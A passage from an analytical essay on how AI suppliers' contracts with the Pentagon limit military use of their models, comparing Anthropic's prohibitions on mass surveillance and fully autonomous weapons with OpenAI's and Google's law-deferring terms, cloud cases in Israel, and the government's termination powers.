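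The difference between a static and a dynamic reference matters mainly when the law becomes more permissive. If the law becomes stricter, the agency has to obey it regardless of the contract, and a static reference only keeps the old requirement in place alongside the new one.

Freezing a text also settles more when the text is a rule than when it is a standard. If a contract freezes a seven-day deadline, the deadline stays at seven days. If it freezes the words "unreasonable searches", the parties can still argue about whether a new kind of data analysis counts as a search at all. They would have to specify whether the freeze also covers existing court decisions and official interpretations.

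Outside references can fail in other ways. In a case Scott and Triantis discuss, Eastern Air Lines bought jet fuel from Gulf Oil at a price tied to a published listing for crude oil. After the oil crisis of the 1970s, the listing stopped following the market price because of government regulation, and the court refused to choose a substitute. Scott and Triantis suggest that the parties could have named the listing "or any other appropriate index", which would have given them a rule for normal times and a standard to fall back on. An AI contract could similarly name a statute and add a general duty to preserve equivalent protection if the statute changes. An outside judge would again have to decide what is equivalent. The Pentagon's suppliers are also in a weaker position than Eastern was, because the government is the other party to their contracts and can change the reference.

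### Where technical safeguards fit

A technical safeguard is closest to a rule, because its content is set before anyone types a request and software applies it without further judgment. It is more rigid than the restaurant's sign, because the doorman could make an exception for the placid dog, while a simple filter has no way to make exceptions based on its purpose.

Some safeguards are also as clear as a speed limit. If OpenAI serves a model only from the cloud, everyone can understand what that excludes. A trained classifier is harder to categorize as a rule or a standard. Its developers typically show it many examples of acceptable and unacceptable requests, and it learns an unwritten boundary between them. The boundary is fixed in advance, as in a rule, but an analyst cannot look it up and may find it as hard to predict as a judge's view of what is reasonable. It will also be over- and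 under-inclusive, and developers can measure by how much only through testing.

Many systems combine rules and standards. A classifier may flag a request for a person to review, and that person then applies something like a standard. OpenAI's arrangement, which includes automatic classifiers and security-cleared staff, could combine both.

Who can change a safeguard later depends on where it runs. Once Anthropic hands over a copy of Claude, it cannot change the refusals it trained into that copy, so for Anthropic they work much like a static reference until it supplies a new version. A classifier that OpenAI runs on its own systems can change whenever OpenAI retrains it, so it is more like a moving reference to a text that the developer controls.

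## Specific prohibitions on use

Much of the meaning of Anthropic's two prohibitions depends on who interprets them. They look like rules, but "mass surveillance" is about as open to interpretation as "drive reasonably". In the 2025–26 talks, the two sides tried to settle more of that meaning in the contract and also argued about whether a supplier should set such limits at all.

### The two limits and the reasons for them

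The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes a sworn declaration that the policy for Pentagon users "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the D.C. Circuit's opinion uses almost the same words. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit, says the limits were in a government addendum to its general usage policy, and that the company has never supplied a model to any customer without such a policy.

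In public, Amodei usually says "fully autonomous weapons", by which he means weapons that choose and attack targets without any human involvement. He supports partly autonomous weapons like those both armies use in Ukraine.

His main argument against fully autonomous weapons is that Claude is not reliable enough, and a mistake could kill civilians or American troops. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he also raised the problem of oversight, since an army of drones could operate without any soldiers deciding whom to shoot.

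On surveillance, Amodei argued that Congress and the courts had not written existing law with AI in mind. An agency can legally obtain location records, browsing histories and lists of contacts that reveal little individually. A person would need weeks to assemble them into a picture of someone's life, but a model can do it for millions of people. He also argued that Claude might be unreliable and collect more about Americans than its user intended.

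Both reasons could expire, because models may become reliable enough for weapons and Congress may update the law. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, notes in The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown* that Amodei left room to support fully autonomous weapons later. She thinks AI companies keep their military policies vague so that their leaders stay flexible. A flat ban would still apply after the reason for it had gone. The parties could instead tie the ban to a reliability test, but they would then have to agree on the test and who runs it.

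### What Anthropic gave up

Judge Lin's account of the talks does not list the restrictions that Anthropic agreed to drop. Michael described some of the old terms to Pirate Wires (2026). He said that when he took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025, he found 25 pages of things he could not do, including using Claude to plan kinetic strikes, meaning attacks with bombs, missiles or other physical force. Fortune (2026) also reported that the terms barred "lethal" and "kinetic" uses.

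If those accounts are right, Anthropic made a large concession, going from forbidding its model's use in planning any air strike to forbidding its use only in strikes that no human decides on. But the accounts are hard to reconcile with Michael's own memorandum of March 2026, in which he described Claude's use in the military's warfighting systems as clearly permitted under Anthropic's terms with the prime contractor. He may have been talking about two different agreements.

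The two remaining limits restrict use but not development. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), an Intercept article based on more than 400 pages of contract papers obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, reports that the July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all provide for refining models for areas including "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that this casts doubt on the companies' supposed limits. The phrase is weak evidence of a contradiction, since it also covers unarmed drones and Anthropic openly offered to help the Pentagon make autonomous weapons more reliable. But it does show that a company can keep its promise about use while helping to build the capability the promise concerns.

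### "As appropriate"

The Pentagon's drafts accepted some limits but qualified them. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Michael's description of one clause, under which the department would ensure "appropriate human oversight", monitor the system and keep the ability to override or disable it, "as appropriate". According to thezvi, who relied partly on private sources, Anthropic's lawyers regarded those words as a loophole. The clause would not require an override for a weapon if the Pentagon decided that one was not appropriate. A company spokesperson likewise told Fortune (2026) on the record that legalese in the Pentagon's offer would let the department disregard the safeguards.

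Strange Loop Canon's *Aligning Anthropic* defends the phrase as ordinary drafting, since lawyers cannot list every eventuality. The Pentagon could also have good reasons to want some leeway. An enemy might capture an override and use it to switch off a weapon, as thezvi acknowledges, so a duty to install one everywhere would be over-inclusive. But the Pentagon would nearly always decide what was appropriate, so Anthropic had good reason to worry about two words that would be harmless in most contracts.

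### Purchased data about Americans

Most public information about the last day of talks comes from unnamed sources who spoke to the Atlantic and the New York Times, whose reports The Decoder summarises. According to the Atlantic, Anthropic learned on the morning of 27 February that Hegseth's team would remove the words "as appropriate". By the afternoon it was clear that the two sides still disagreed about bulk data on Americans.

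The New York Times reported that Michael wanted permission to collect and process unclassified commercial data, including locations and browsing histories. The Atlantic's longer list included Google searches, questions people had asked chatbots, and credit card transactions. Anthropic offered to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in return for a binding guarantee that the Pentagon would not use Claude on unclassified commercial data about Americans. The Pentagon refused. A post by thezvi gives a similar account, but the three writers may have talked to the same people.

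Evidence from named people supports the outline of this story, but not the list of datasets. *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (The Next Web, 2026) describes emails in the court record in which Amodei objected to "all lawful uses" because American law permits domestic surveillance. He told Michael that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

Michael told Pirate Wires that AI companies buy databases and scrape the internet on a huge scale, so he found it "sort of nuts" that they would forbid the Pentagon to do the same. He also said that domestic surveillance was not the Pentagon's business and called both of Anthropic's limits red herrings. The comparison with AI companies has some force as a charge of hypocrisy, but it doesn't address Amodei's concern, because an AI company cannot arrest anyone or send soldiers to their home.

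### The telephone call

The most damaging story about Anthropic's limits concerns a meeting on 4 December 2025. In a sworn declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it "would have to call Anthropic in real time" for an exception to one of the prohibitions. In a fuller account to Pirate Wires, he said he had asked about a barrage of hypersonic missiles that left 90 seconds to act, too little time for a person to respond. He recalled being told that this might be an exception, "but just call me every time something happens".

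The story first became public through unnamed sources. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported two versions. People familiar with the administration said that Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack. People familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered to exempt missile defence. An Anthropic spokesman called the first version "patently false" and said that every draft the company proposed would have allowed missile defence and similar uses.

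Michael says 20 people in the room could confirm his account. His sworn statement carries more weight than an anonymous quotation, but he wrote it in March 2026, when he was defending the government's decision in court. Anthropic denies in its brief that it ever asked for an approval role. Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond the usage policy.

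The accounts may differ less than they seem to. Michael himself recalls that Anthropic accepted an exception for a laser that defends a sleeping base against a drone swarm, and says the company was also open to automation in Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. The two sides could have agreed on every example they discussed and still disagreed about what would happen in an emergency they hadn't discussed.

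### Testing the wording

Suppose a model picks targets from drone video and an officer approves each one before the weapon fires. The officer approves one every five seconds, or 5,760 in an eight-hour shift. Nobody can check much in five seconds, so most of the model's mistakes would get through. Amodei's definition of a fully autonomous weapon does not cover this system, because a person is still in the loop, so the prohibition is under-inclusive in this case.

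A contract could require a person to review each target for at least a minute. That would be easy to audit, but an officer might spend the minute looking at another screen, and the delay would block some quick decisions that were plainly right. Requiring "meaningful" human review would fit the purpose better, but somebody would have to decide what counted as meaningful.

According to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Claude for "target identification" in the bombing of Iran. Whether this use came close to the example depends on how carefully officers checked each target, which Anthropic cannot see. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether his company's tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

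The limit on surveillance may not cover a single search of a purchased database. In comments that thezvi reproduces, Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, gives the example of asking who in Tulsa had a Samsung phone around 41st Street on 2 March. Carson was testing OpenAI's amended contract, which rules out deliberate "tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, by arguing as an unscrupulous government lawyer would. Such a lawyer would say that surveillance, as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act defines it, means intercepting communications, not analysing purchased data. The lawyer would add that tracking needs a particular target and monitoring has to continue over time, so one search with no named target is neither.

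Much of that argument would also work against Anthropic's wording, and the word "mass" adds a further difficulty. The search might return 40 names, which hardly sounds like mass surveillance, but the model has to go through the movements of a whole city to find them.

Peter Asaro, co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, takes the opposite view. He told Scientific American that any mass data collection someone asks an AI to look at is, in a sense, mass surveillance by definition. On that reading, the prohibition would cover the Tulsa search. It would also stop the army from searching purchased data to check whether its own soldiers' phones were revealing a base's location.

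Anthropic's last reported proposal left less room for such disagreement because it named a kind of data instead of an activity. An analyst can usually tell whether a dataset is commercial. The proposal would still have blocked the search for the soldiers' phones, and it might not have covered the same records if the agency had obtained them from another part of government instead of a data broker. But it was much closer to a rule than "mass surveillance" is. If the unnamed sources are right, the Pentagon rejected it because it was clear enough to stop something the Pentagon wanted to do.

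The weapons limit covers too much when applied to missile defence. A system that has 90 seconds to tell a warhead from a decoy and choose an interceptor cannot wait for an officer's approval, so a contract that forbids autonomous weapons forbids this system. If the contract instead prohibits "lethal" autonomous warfare, the Pentagon could argue that destroying an unmanned missile kills nobody. Anthropic's concern about reliability still applies, because the system might mistake an airliner for a missile, but doing nothing is also far more dangerous than usual.

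An exemption for missile defence would resolve that case, but the agency could stretch it. Michael wrote to Amodei that the Pentagon saw no distinction between defensive and offensive weapons. On that view, the agency could apply the exemption to an automated strike on a missile launcher and its crew, on the ground that the launcher was about to fire again. The drafters could prevent this by exempting only attacks on unmanned objects in flight. That would cover the missile barrage and the drone swarm, but not a piloted bomber approaching at night, a case Michael would presumably have raised next.

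### Does a prohibition give the supplier a veto?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In May 2026 Sharon Swingle, a Justice Department lawyer, told the D.C. Circuit that the military feared the company was in effect demanding "an operational veto" on lawful uses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

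The objection is partly practical. Michael said that he could not know every exception for a department of three million people or predict the future. An unnamed Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." Strange Loop Canon makes the same point from outside the government, arguing that once a supplier has exempted missile defence, anyone can think of a dozen more cases, and the process has no obvious end.

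Michael argued that the government, not individual technology firms, should have the final say over how it uses the technology, according to a person familiar with the talks who spoke anonymously to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance but have no say over Anthropic's management.

Anthropic replies that it never wanted to approve operations. It asked the Pentagon to accept two limits before the work began. Amodei said publicly that the company had never objected to a particular operation, and Anthropic adds in its brief that he knew of no case where the limits had obstructed one. The company also could not have enforced a veto, because it cannot see or stop a model that the Pentagon is already running.

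This answer is convincing about the prohibitions themselves. A promise made in advance restrains the agency without giving the supplier a say in later decisions, and governments make such promises whenever they sign a contract. The answer is less convincing about exceptions. If the supplier can waive a prohibition on request, it does decide case by case, and the agency has to explain a secret operation to get permission. Anthropic's flexibility therefore strengthened the Pentagon's objection. A ban with no waivers would have avoided that problem but also ruled out the defence of the sleeping base. Exemptions written into the contract beforehand are the best compromise, although they don't cover unforeseen emergencies.

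### What procurement law says about licences

Critics of the Pentagon's position point out that suppliers often limit what the government may do with their products. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, Tillipman argues that such limits are basic procurement law, though much of the public debate treated them as new. How much a supplier can restrict the government's use depends on how the government buys, the type of contract and the terms they negotiate.

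Most federal purchases of AI go through Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which covers commercial products. An agency that buys this way starts from the supplier's standard terms, including its usage policy. It can ask for broader rights than other customers get, but the supplier does not have to agree and may charge for them. If the agency buys AI as an add-on to an existing software agreement, or through a government-wide catalogue, it is usually bound by terms it has little power to change.

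The regulation has long required agencies to accept the licence that a software company customarily offers the public, provided that the licence is consistent with federal law and otherwise meets the government's needs. A clause that promises the supplier unlimited compensation is inconsistent with federal law, because officials may not commit money that Congress has not appropriated, but a ban on a particular use does not create that problem. The Pentagon could more plausibly argue that a model it cannot use for some lawful missions does not meet its needs. That would justify refusing to buy the model, but it would not entitle the Pentagon to get it on other terms.

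Anthropic's award was an other transaction agreement, so none of these defaults applied to it. The Pentagon could ask for all lawful uses, and Anthropic could refuse. Tillipman accepts that, from the government's point of view, explicit exceptions to lawful use let a contractor decide which lawful uses are off-limits. Her argument shows that Anthropic's request was legitimate, but not that the Pentagon was wrong to reject it.

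An agency that dislikes a supplier's limits can buy from someone else, and nobody in the dispute denied this. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon off Claude, and Judge Lin called the department "undisputedly free" to choose its supplier. A prohibition that the customer can escape by changing supplier is a weak veto, though it is stronger while the customer has no substitute ready, as on the Pentagon's classified networks in February 2026.

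### Microsoft, Google and Amazon in Israel

Two Israeli cloud computing cases show what happens to a prohibition after the customer has signed the contract. In cloud computing, the supplier runs the service on its own machines and can cut it off.

Microsoft's standard terms forbid customers to use its services for mass surveillance of civilians. In August 2025 the Guardian and the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The reporters relied on leaked documents and sources in Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. Microsoft had reviewed its work for the Israeli military that spring and said it had found no evidence that the defence ministry had broken its terms.

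After the Guardian's report, Microsoft opened a second review. It examined its own financial records, internal documents and messages because it had promised not to read the data of its customer, the Israeli defence ministry. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that these records supported parts of the Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including certain storage and AI services, but continued its other work for the Israeli government. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access itself.

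Microsoft's vague prohibition on "mass surveillance" did have an effect. The company interpreted the term itself, without needing a court, and switched the services off. But it acted only after journalists had found the breach, and it could do so only because it still controlled the machines. Anthropic did not control the machines at the Pentagon, and outsiders would have learned of a breach there only through a leak.

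Project Nimbus is a contract worth about $1.2 billion, signed in 2021, under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli government, including the military. In October 2025 the same three outlets reported, based on leaked Israeli finance ministry documents, that the companies may not suspend or restrict Israel's access to their services, even if they change their policies or believe Israel has broken their standard terms. Government users may reportedly use any service as long as they respect Israeli law, do not infringe copyright and do not resell the technology. Google had said publicly that Nimbus customers must follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy. Both companies denied evading any legal obligations.

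The full contract is not public, so the report relies on the leaked papers and the journalists' sources. If the report is accurate, Israel's negotiators foresaw that employees, shareholders or foreign courts might press a supplier to withdraw, and they removed the supplier's right to do so at the start. Google and Amazon could then keep a prohibition in their published policies but would have no power to enforce it against this customer.

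The Guardian's sources said Unit 8200 moved its recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August report and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. If the unit bought that storage under Nimbus, the reported terms would prevent Amazon from doing what Microsoft did.

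## Deference to current law

Under the reported terms of Project Nimbus, Israeli law is nearly the only limit on what the Israeli military may do with Google's and Amazon's services. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon also uses the law as its baseline, but it mentions weapons and surveillance as well. Those passages add limits only if they forbid something the law allows.

### The text of February 2026

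The first sentence of the contract text that OpenAI published lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", provided the use is consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The Pentagon already had to follow the law, and it sets its own operational requirements, so only the protocols could in principle add a restriction. A protocol can be stricter than the law, but the published text does not identify any protocols.

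The next sentence bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct" autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy ...". This would be much like Anthropic's prohibition if it were unconditional, but the condition limits it to what some other text already forbids, and there may be no such text. In a letter to Hegseth in July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that no law bans lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's own policy calls for "human judgment", so its lawyers could argue that nothing requires "human control" and that the condition is never met. The sentence also bars the Pentagon from letting the model make other high-stakes decisions, but only where existing authorities require a human to approve them.

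The agreement then cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and requires rigorous testing of AI in such systems before deployment. The directive already requires this testing, so the clause adds nothing while the directive is in force. The citation includes the directive's date, 25 January 2023, which might preserve the testing requirement if the Pentagon later relaxed it, though lawyers dispute whether a contract can bind the parties to an earlier version of the law. The clause also implies that the Pentagon is allowed to use autonomous weapons.

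For intelligence work, the Pentagon promises to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, its own directives and Executive Order 12333, the presidential order on what intelligence agencies may collect. All of these already bind it. It also promises not to use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. This may not be an independent limit, because monitoring is arguably not unconstrained if a supervisor has to approve each search, and the sentence ends "as consistent with these authorities", which refers to the laws and rules already listed. The last sentence bars domestic law enforcement except as the Posse Comitatus Act and other laws permit. That 1878 act is already the main limit on using the military to enforce the law.

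As published, the February text therefore forbade almost nothing that the law allowed. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) likewise describes the deal as allowing any use the government deems legal. OpenAI disagrees. Its public red lines are unconditional, and its spokesman Nate Evans told The Intercept in September that the signed agreement reflects them. If it does, the unconditional ban on autonomous weapons must be in an unpublished part. OpenAI also says that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and that the contract makes this explicit, but the phrase "mass domestic surveillance" does not appear in the February clauses.

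Repeating the law in a contract makes an illegal use a breach of contract as well, which OpenAI says would allow it to terminate. This might matter because ordinary citizens have trouble getting courts to hear challenges to surveillance. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous writers who consulted an expert in national security law, notes that courts have mostly refused to let anyone test the president's claim to an inherent power over foreign intelligence surveillance. A supplier could sue over its own contract without proving that the government had spied on it, though it would still have to find out about the breach.

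### What the law allows

The main American text on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. It is policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without Congress. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to a Department of Defense announcement, senior officials must also review an autonomous weapon before the military develops and deploys it, unless the weapon is exempt. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 version exempts some supervised systems that defend unmanned vehicles, as long as they target equipment and not people.

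The directive does not define "appropriate". The guest post quotes the government's position that the word is "a flexible term" whose meaning can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within a weapon. An officer who approves a target every five seconds would satisfy the directive if the Pentagon thought five seconds appropriate. The Pentagon could also argue that a commander who chooses the area, time and type of target beforehand has exercised judgment, even if the weapon then finds the targets itself.

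The directive may soon become looser. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum that, according to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December. The same memorandum also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes, and neither step needed a vote in Congress.

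Five days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would put the phrase about human judgment into statute and define it more fully. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the military would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The bill would also make the Pentagon's review process a legal requirement. However, the draft largely endorses autonomous weapons, and it is not yet law.

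The law on surveillance is stricter, but unevenly so. An agency that wants to wiretap a particular American generally needs a court's permission. The rule for bulk interception, according to Astral Codex Ten, is roughly that agencies may not seek Americans' data en masse but may keep what they pick up incidentally. If they tap an undersea cable to find al-Qaeda messages and also get data on millions of Americans, they can store it all and search it for specific people. Officials use "collecting" to mean searching the stored data, which is how a director of national intelligence could deny under oath that the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans.

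Data for sale is the largest gap, as Amodei had argued. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, likewise told Fortune (2026) in March that agencies may lawfully buy information from data brokers and analyse it with AI. The main exception named in the guest post is some mobile phone location data, because of a 2018 Supreme Court decision. That case concerned records investigators had demanded from phone companies, so it less clearly covers records sold on the open market. Warren wrote in July that the Pentagon regularly acquires vast commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data.

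Until recently, high costs limited surveillance that the law allowed. Suppose an agency buys records on a million people, and an analyst needs a week to work out one person's habits and friends. Covering everybody would take about 20,000 working years, so the agency would do it only for a few suspects. If a model can do the same job for 10 cents a person, the agency can cover everybody for $100,000. The guest post suggests that an agency could lawfully go further and use AI to score each citizen for "presumed loyalty".

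### The amendment of March 2026

OpenAI's amendment goes well beyond the February text. It bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and adds that the Pentagon understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The February text mentioned only "private information". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that this left the Pentagon free to use location, browsing and financial data from brokers.

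The amendment appears to forbid something legal, since agencies may lawfully buy and analyse commercial data. It is therefore a specific prohibition in an agreement that otherwise defers to the law. It is wider than Anthropic's in one respect, because it is not limited to "mass" surveillance. Brad Carson, the former Army general counsel whose comments thezvi reproduces, thought the language was an improvement if the Pentagon carried it out in good faith. He called the limit on commercial data new and needed, and wrote that history usually justifies trusting intelligence officials to act in good faith.

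Carson sets out the argument an unscrupulous government lawyer could make, which shows how much of the contract would survive a bad-faith reading. The argument is weakest in claiming that "surveillance" has the same narrow meaning as in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and so excludes the analysis of purchased data. The act defines "electronic surveillance", while the contract uses only the word "surveillance". The lawyer's reading would also make the amendment's reference to commercially acquired information pointless, and courts usually avoid interpretations that leave words without effect.

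Carson's lawyer has a stronger argument in the claim that a single search with no named target is neither "tracking" nor "monitoring". An agency could make that claim about each search even if it searched every morning for people who had gone to the mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York, another of Carson's examples. Anybody who saw a year's searches together would call them monitoring, but an outsider is unlikely to see even one. The lawyer also relies on the words "the Department understands", which sound weaker than a plain statement that the limitation prohibits something.

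Tillipman is more worried about two other phrases. One is "Consistent with applicable laws", which opens the amendment and could either reinforce the prohibition or confine it to what the law already forbids. Under the second reading, the amendment would not limit agencies' use of bought data, which the law allows, and would add almost nothing to the February text. The explicit mention of bought data is a good reason to reject that reading, but Tillipman thinks the agreement's structure favours it, because the Pentagon interprets the legal authorities that define the agreement's limits.

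Tillipman is also concerned about the word "intentionally". Suppose an analyst asks the model to map a foreign official's contacts, and the answer includes profiles of 300 Americans. The analyst was interested in the official, so the Pentagon could call the profiles incidental, as agencies do with intercepted messages. Tillipman says the contract would need either a definition of domestic surveillance that covers such foreseeable by-products or a procedure for handling them. The published text has neither. thezvi also quotes the head of a law firm, who says intention is harder to prove than recklessness or negligence.

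The amendment does not change the sentence on weapons. The two published sentences do not include the promise to keep the National Security Agency off OpenAI's services. OpenAI says the Pentagon "affirmed" that promise. It may restrain surveillance more than the amendment's wording does, because it depends on who uses the system rather than on what counts as surveillance.

Charlie Bullock, whom thezvi also quotes, could not understand why the Pentagon would accept this language just after punishing Anthropic for requesting something very similar. According to Tillipman, the Pentagon accepted it because OpenAI's structure looked like an agreement instead of a constraint and removed the risk that a supplier would disable the system mid-operation.

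### The case for deference

Gaps in the law don't by themselves mean that a software company should fill them. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the people most accountable to Americans should define the terms of war, rather than "profit-seeking corporations". Thayer is an attorney at the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

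The argument is stronger than its origin in an advocacy group might suggest. One supplier may want to protect civil liberties, but another might forbid operations against a country where it hopes to sell its products. If the first may restrict what an elected government lawfully does, so may the second, and voters cannot remove either. Some critics of military AI share this concern. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that it was worrying for private corporations to decide matters in war that are "ultimately state obligations", including the guardrails that constrain a state's military.

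The law also has public procedures for correcting mistakes, whereas a company can rewrite its usage policy without a hearing or a vote. After the September 2001 attacks, George W. Bush's administration collected telephone and internet records in bulk without warrants, and Congress eventually ended the programme with the USA FREEDOM Act. The Senate committee's draft on autonomous weapons is largely based on a Democratic bill that the Republican majority accepted.

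A single body of law is easier to follow than a separate list of prohibitions from each supplier. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. If each company had five prohibitions with its own definitions, there would be 40 to learn, and an officer whose request passed through three companies' models would have to check 15. The military already trains its people in the law, so they may well comply better with it than with 40 prohibitions they have to look up.

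These arguments make a strong case for leaving the limits to Congress and the courts. But they support an all-lawful-uses clause only if the law addresses what a model can do and somebody outside the agency has a say in what it means.

### Gaps in the law and who interprets it

The law does not fully address bulk analysis of bought data, and its main text on autonomous weapons is a directive that the Pentagon can change. If Congress has knowingly chosen to let agencies buy data, as a defender of deference could argue, it did so when nobody could afford to analyse a whole country's records. Congress also cannot easily reconsider without knowing what the Pentagon does. Warren complained in July that, despite earlier requests, the department had told Congress only that its AI contracts allow "lawful operational use". The Pentagon has also said little about how it applies its own review process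 for autonomous weapons, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

Whether an outsider interprets the law depends on the activity. If an intelligence agency wants to wiretap an American it suspects of spying, a judge on a special court must first agree that the law allows it. An agency usually doesn't need a court's approval to buy data. The Pentagon writes and interprets its own directive on autonomous weapons, and grants approvals under it. Its leaders answer to an elected president, which provides some democratic accountability, but no legislature voted for the directive.

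The Bush administration's programme is evidence for both sides of the debate. Congress ended it, but until then it operated on an executive-branch legal opinion that the president had inherent power to authorise it. Many Justice Department officials threatened to resign over the programme. If a supplier had sold the government a model for "all lawful purposes" at the time, the government would have said that the clause covered the programme. Tillipman expects the same pattern with AI. A supplier and the government may agree today on what the Fourth Amendment requires, but the government can later change its interpretation, and a supplier that objects may wait months or years for a ruling.

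Deference is therefore easiest to defend for wiretaps, where a statute sets limits and a court applies them. It is much harder to defend for bought data and autonomous weapons. A supplier that insists on a prohibition there overrides no limit set by Congress, although it still refuses something an elected administration wants.

### Google, xAI and the agreements of May 2026

Later agreements seem to defer to the government even more. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The deal amended an existing $200 million contract, according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post includes some of the reported wording, which Reuters could not verify. Under that wording, both sides agree that the system is not meant for, and "should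 not be used for", domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control".

This wording is better than OpenAI's sentence on weapons because it explicitly includes target selection and applies even if no other text requires human control. But "should not" is weaker than "shall not", and the Pentagon would again decide what is "appropriate". The grammar also leaves it unclear whether the condition applies only to weapons or also to surveillance. If it applies to both, the Pentagon could conduct mass surveillance of Americans as long as it considered the human oversight appropriate.

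The reported agreement also denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Tom's Hardware reports that Google must help modify its safety settings and filters when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it keeps full control of its safety stack. In February, after an internal ethics review, Google limited its military work in another way by withdrawing from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms.

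Much less is known about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which reached a deal for classified systems in February 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that xAI granted the Pentagon broad access, but the wording is not public. Tillipman quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling employees that at least one rival, presumably xAI, would effectively tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want," but this is a competitor's guess. The contract papers that The Intercept obtained offer a little more evidence. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February has a "System Oversight" section, which the government blacked out completely, and none of the released Google or xAI papers has one. However, the Pentagon had not yet released those two companies' documents for classified networks, which may contain a similar section.

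The eight companies in the May announcement were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Nvidia, SpaceX (which now includes xAI) and the start-up Reflection. Warren asked Hegseth whether all eight had the same terms, whether any had received narrower language than the Pentagon offered Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's contract language had changed since February. Without seeing the contracts, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's limit on purchased data is still in force or whether any other supplier has one.

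## What the state can do as a contracting party

Even if a supplier gets a limit on purchased data into its contract, the US government has powers that ordinary customers lack. It can end most of its contracts whenever it likes, can often order changes to them, and can alter the laws and policies they refer to. If a dispute reaches court, it can also withhold evidence as a state secret.

### Ending or changing the contract

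Termination for convenience lets the government end a contract even when the supplier has done nothing wrong. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the supplier ordinarily recovers its costs so far, the reasonable expense of winding up, and a reasonable profit on the work it has done, but not the profit it expected on the remaining work.

Suppose a developer agrees to do work for 100 that will cost it 80, and the customer cancels halfway, before paying anything. A private customer with no right to cancel would normally owe 60, the 40 already spent plus the whole expected profit of 20. The government would owe 50 plus the cost of winding up, because the developer has earned only half the profit.

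Under an other transaction agreement, the state might owe nothing if it terminates. Bell (2024), in *U.S. Department of Defense Issues Updated "Other Transactions Guide"*, quotes the Pentagon's advice to its officials that termination "does not necessarily mean that the other party should be compensated". The Pentagon also tells them to consider what risks suppliers in the industry usually take, including whether payment is due only at a milestone. If the agreement had such a term and the developer in the example was a month short of its first milestone, it would receive nothing for the 40 it had spent.

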